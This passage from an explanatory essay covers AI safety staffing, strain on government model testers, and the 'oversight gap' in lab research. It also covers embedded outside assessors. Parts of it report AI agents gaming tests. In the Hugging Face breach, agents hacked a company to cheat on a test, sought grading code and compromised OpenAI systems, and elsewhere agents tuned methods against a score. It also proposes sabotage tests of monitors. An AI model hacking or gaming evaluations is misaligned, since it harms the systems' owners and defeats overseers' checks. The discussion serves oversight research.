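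Many of the institute's staff took the government job anyway, The Star reports, turning down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". The institute's co-founder, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. He may have given up a very large sum, since the company's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026.

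People move in both directions between the labs and government or nonprofits. The institute's chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist also came from the frontier labs. Higher pay draws people to the labs. Nobody seems to have published a count of these moves, so it is unclear whether government and nonprofits are losing safety staff to labs overall. When a safety researcher moves to a lab, the total number of safety staff stays the same, but fewer of them are independent of the labs. METR has about 31 technical staff, so it would lose about 3% of them each time a lab hired one.

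Labs also compete with each other for safety staff. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to help it attract top engineers, and that Google DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers. Such a clause hurts a researcher more when AI is moving quickly, because a year away from the work is a larger share of the time they have left to influence it.

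Capabilities researchers may move to safety because they expect the work to last longer. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and sees a 30% chance each year that AI ends demand for their skill. By the formula used earlier, their future pay is worth $2.9 million. If the yearly chance were only 10% in safety work, they would be better off switching at any salary above about $430,000. If they switched within the same lab, they would also keep their shares. But at the UK institute's top salary, the yearly chance would have to be below 2% for the move to leave them better off, so people who make it must have other reasons.

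This calculation assumes that safety skills outlast capabilities skills. That is plausible for someone who investigates whether a model is deceiving its testers, but much less plausible for someone who tunes methods against a score, which Anthropic's agents have done.

The main shortage in safety research is of experienced people who can design research and supervise others. There are plenty of applicants, and fellowships that train people in the field turn most of them away. Automation does little to produce experienced researchers if it removes the simpler projects on which beginners learn.

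### Strain on the people who test models

이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), recounts a *Financial Times* report of 22 September that several staff at the UK institute had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense testing before each new generation of models and the alarming speed at which the technology was spreading and improving. The article also describes anxiety and exhaustion among people who build models.

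"Several" people in an organisation of over 100 is too vague to give a rate of leave, and people in other demanding government jobs also take leave because of their work. But testers have two sources of strain that most office workers don't. They spend their days on what might go badly wrong, and they can't control their deadlines. The institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. If AI research speeds up and labs release models more often, testers will have more to test in the same time. When two people in a team of ten go on leave, the other eight each have 25% more work, which makes them more likely to take leave too.

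Long hours are common in the labs too, where some staff have described working more than 90 hours a week, but lab staff also have shares. Government testers earn a fixed salary, and their reward is mostly the feeling that their work makes a difference, which depends partly on the labs' cooperation. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time the institute had missed a major model in this way, and Anthropic had not explained why.

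### Teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Lermen recalls that the team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a huge scale. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after setting it up, when both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety and went to Anthropic. Former staff told reporters that the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

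In the example above, safety research can keep up only if the lab moves many people or chips to it. OpenAI promised a shift of this kind, but the company also decided whether to keep its promise, and a safety team can't legally force its employer to provide more chips.

In 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team, a group of seven whose leader became "chief futurist", according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). The blog is anonymous and very hostile to the labs. Closing a team doesn't necessarily reduce safety work, because a lab may spread its safety staff among product teams, where they hear about problems earlier and can fix them before a launch. But they then report to managers who want the launch to happen. Finding out which effect is larger would require tracking what the former members do and how often they manage to delay a release.

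The head of safeguards research at Anthropic left in February 2026. In October, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Outsiders can learn little from such departures about how many people do safety work at a lab, because the lab can replace someone without announcing it. But a departing leader's knowledge of past arguments and promises is harder to replace.

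Labs have been hiring safety staff too. Meta started a safety team for its superintelligence work in 2025, although the count for that year lists only five people on it. A lab can keep all of its safety staff while their share of the workforce shrinks. Intelligibberish mentions OpenAI's plan to grow to 8,000 employees. If OpenAI reached that size with the 200 safety staff in Olson's estimate, they would make up 2.5% of its workforce.

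### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

Better data would settle some of these questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that labs, governments and outside researchers could track. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an agent's code for errors.

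Suppose a lab's agents run 1,000 experiments a week, and people should check a fifth of them, at an hour each. The lab needs 200 hours of oversight. Its staff have 250 hours available, but because of deadlines they spend only 150 on checks, which leaves a gap of 50 hours. Then the agents start running 5,000 experiments a week. Even if better tools halve the time per check, the lab now needs 500 hours of oversight. If staff use all 250 available hours, the gap is still 250 hours.

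Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight people actually do, since a lab may have enough staff and still skip the checks. They say automation could narrow the gap because agents leave logs that people can inspect, can be monitored constantly in a way human colleagues would hate, and may come to make fewer mistakes than people. But agents also produce far more to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day. AI would have to do nearly all of the checking, and people would mostly review the AI's checks.

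Labs could regularly survey researchers on how much AI speeds up each of their tasks, and compare the answers from safety teams with those from teams such as pretraining. The results would replace the invented "ten" and "three" in the example with real values. Researchers often exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this matters less for a comparison, because if both groups report twice the true speed-up, the ratio between them will still be right. The comparison would mislead if one group exaggerated more, which is quite possible when one group is enthusiastic about AI and the other's job is to distrust it.

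Another measure is the number of researchers on each team. Human resources departments already have these numbers, and publishing them would clear up most of the confusion about the labs' safety staff. A fall would still be hard to interpret, because it might mean that AI had taken over the work, that money was short or that the lab had changed its plans. Numbers can also stay high until shortly before full automation.

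More direct tests measure whether oversight works. A lab could check a random sample of AI-written code and analyses for defects, and compare the work people reviewed closely with the work they only glanced at. It could also instruct agents to sabotage experiments and measure how often monitors detect it. These tests take more effort than a survey, and the results could embarrass the lab. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report the most sensitive measures confidentially to governments, or that governments publish only totals for the whole industry.

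### Assessors the lab doesn't employ

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their labs. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

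The main change is that an assessor from METR, unlike a safety researcher employed by the lab, can report a problem without risking the value of their own shares or annoying the manager who decides their promotion. Embedded assessors can also see more than the UK institute's staff, who get no information about how labs train their top models.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how useful outsiders can be. OpenAI at first indicated that its agents had hacked the company to cheat on a test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of those involved were trying to get the grading software's source code, NPR reports. But OpenAI gave few details about a separate part of the incident, in which agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. Researchers including Kokotajlo considered that part much more worrying.

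The labs still decide what assessors can see and for how long. METR's staff don't need Anthropic's money, but their work depends on its permission. An assessor who expects to lose access after a harsh report may write a milder one. Delays matter more as research speeds up. If a lab is improving its models twice as fast as before, a three-month delay covers as much progress as six months used to, and the finding may concern a model the lab has already replaced.

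There are also very few assessors. The six people at Anthropic amount to about one for every 880 employees. OpenAI's four assessor organisations had roughly 94 technical staff in total in the 2025 count, and most of them have other work. Labs would also like to hire these people. An assessor who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to soften criticism of it, even without owning shares. Barring labs from hiring their assessors for two years would reduce that temptation, but it would also make assessing less attractive to anyone who expects AI research to need people for only a few more years.
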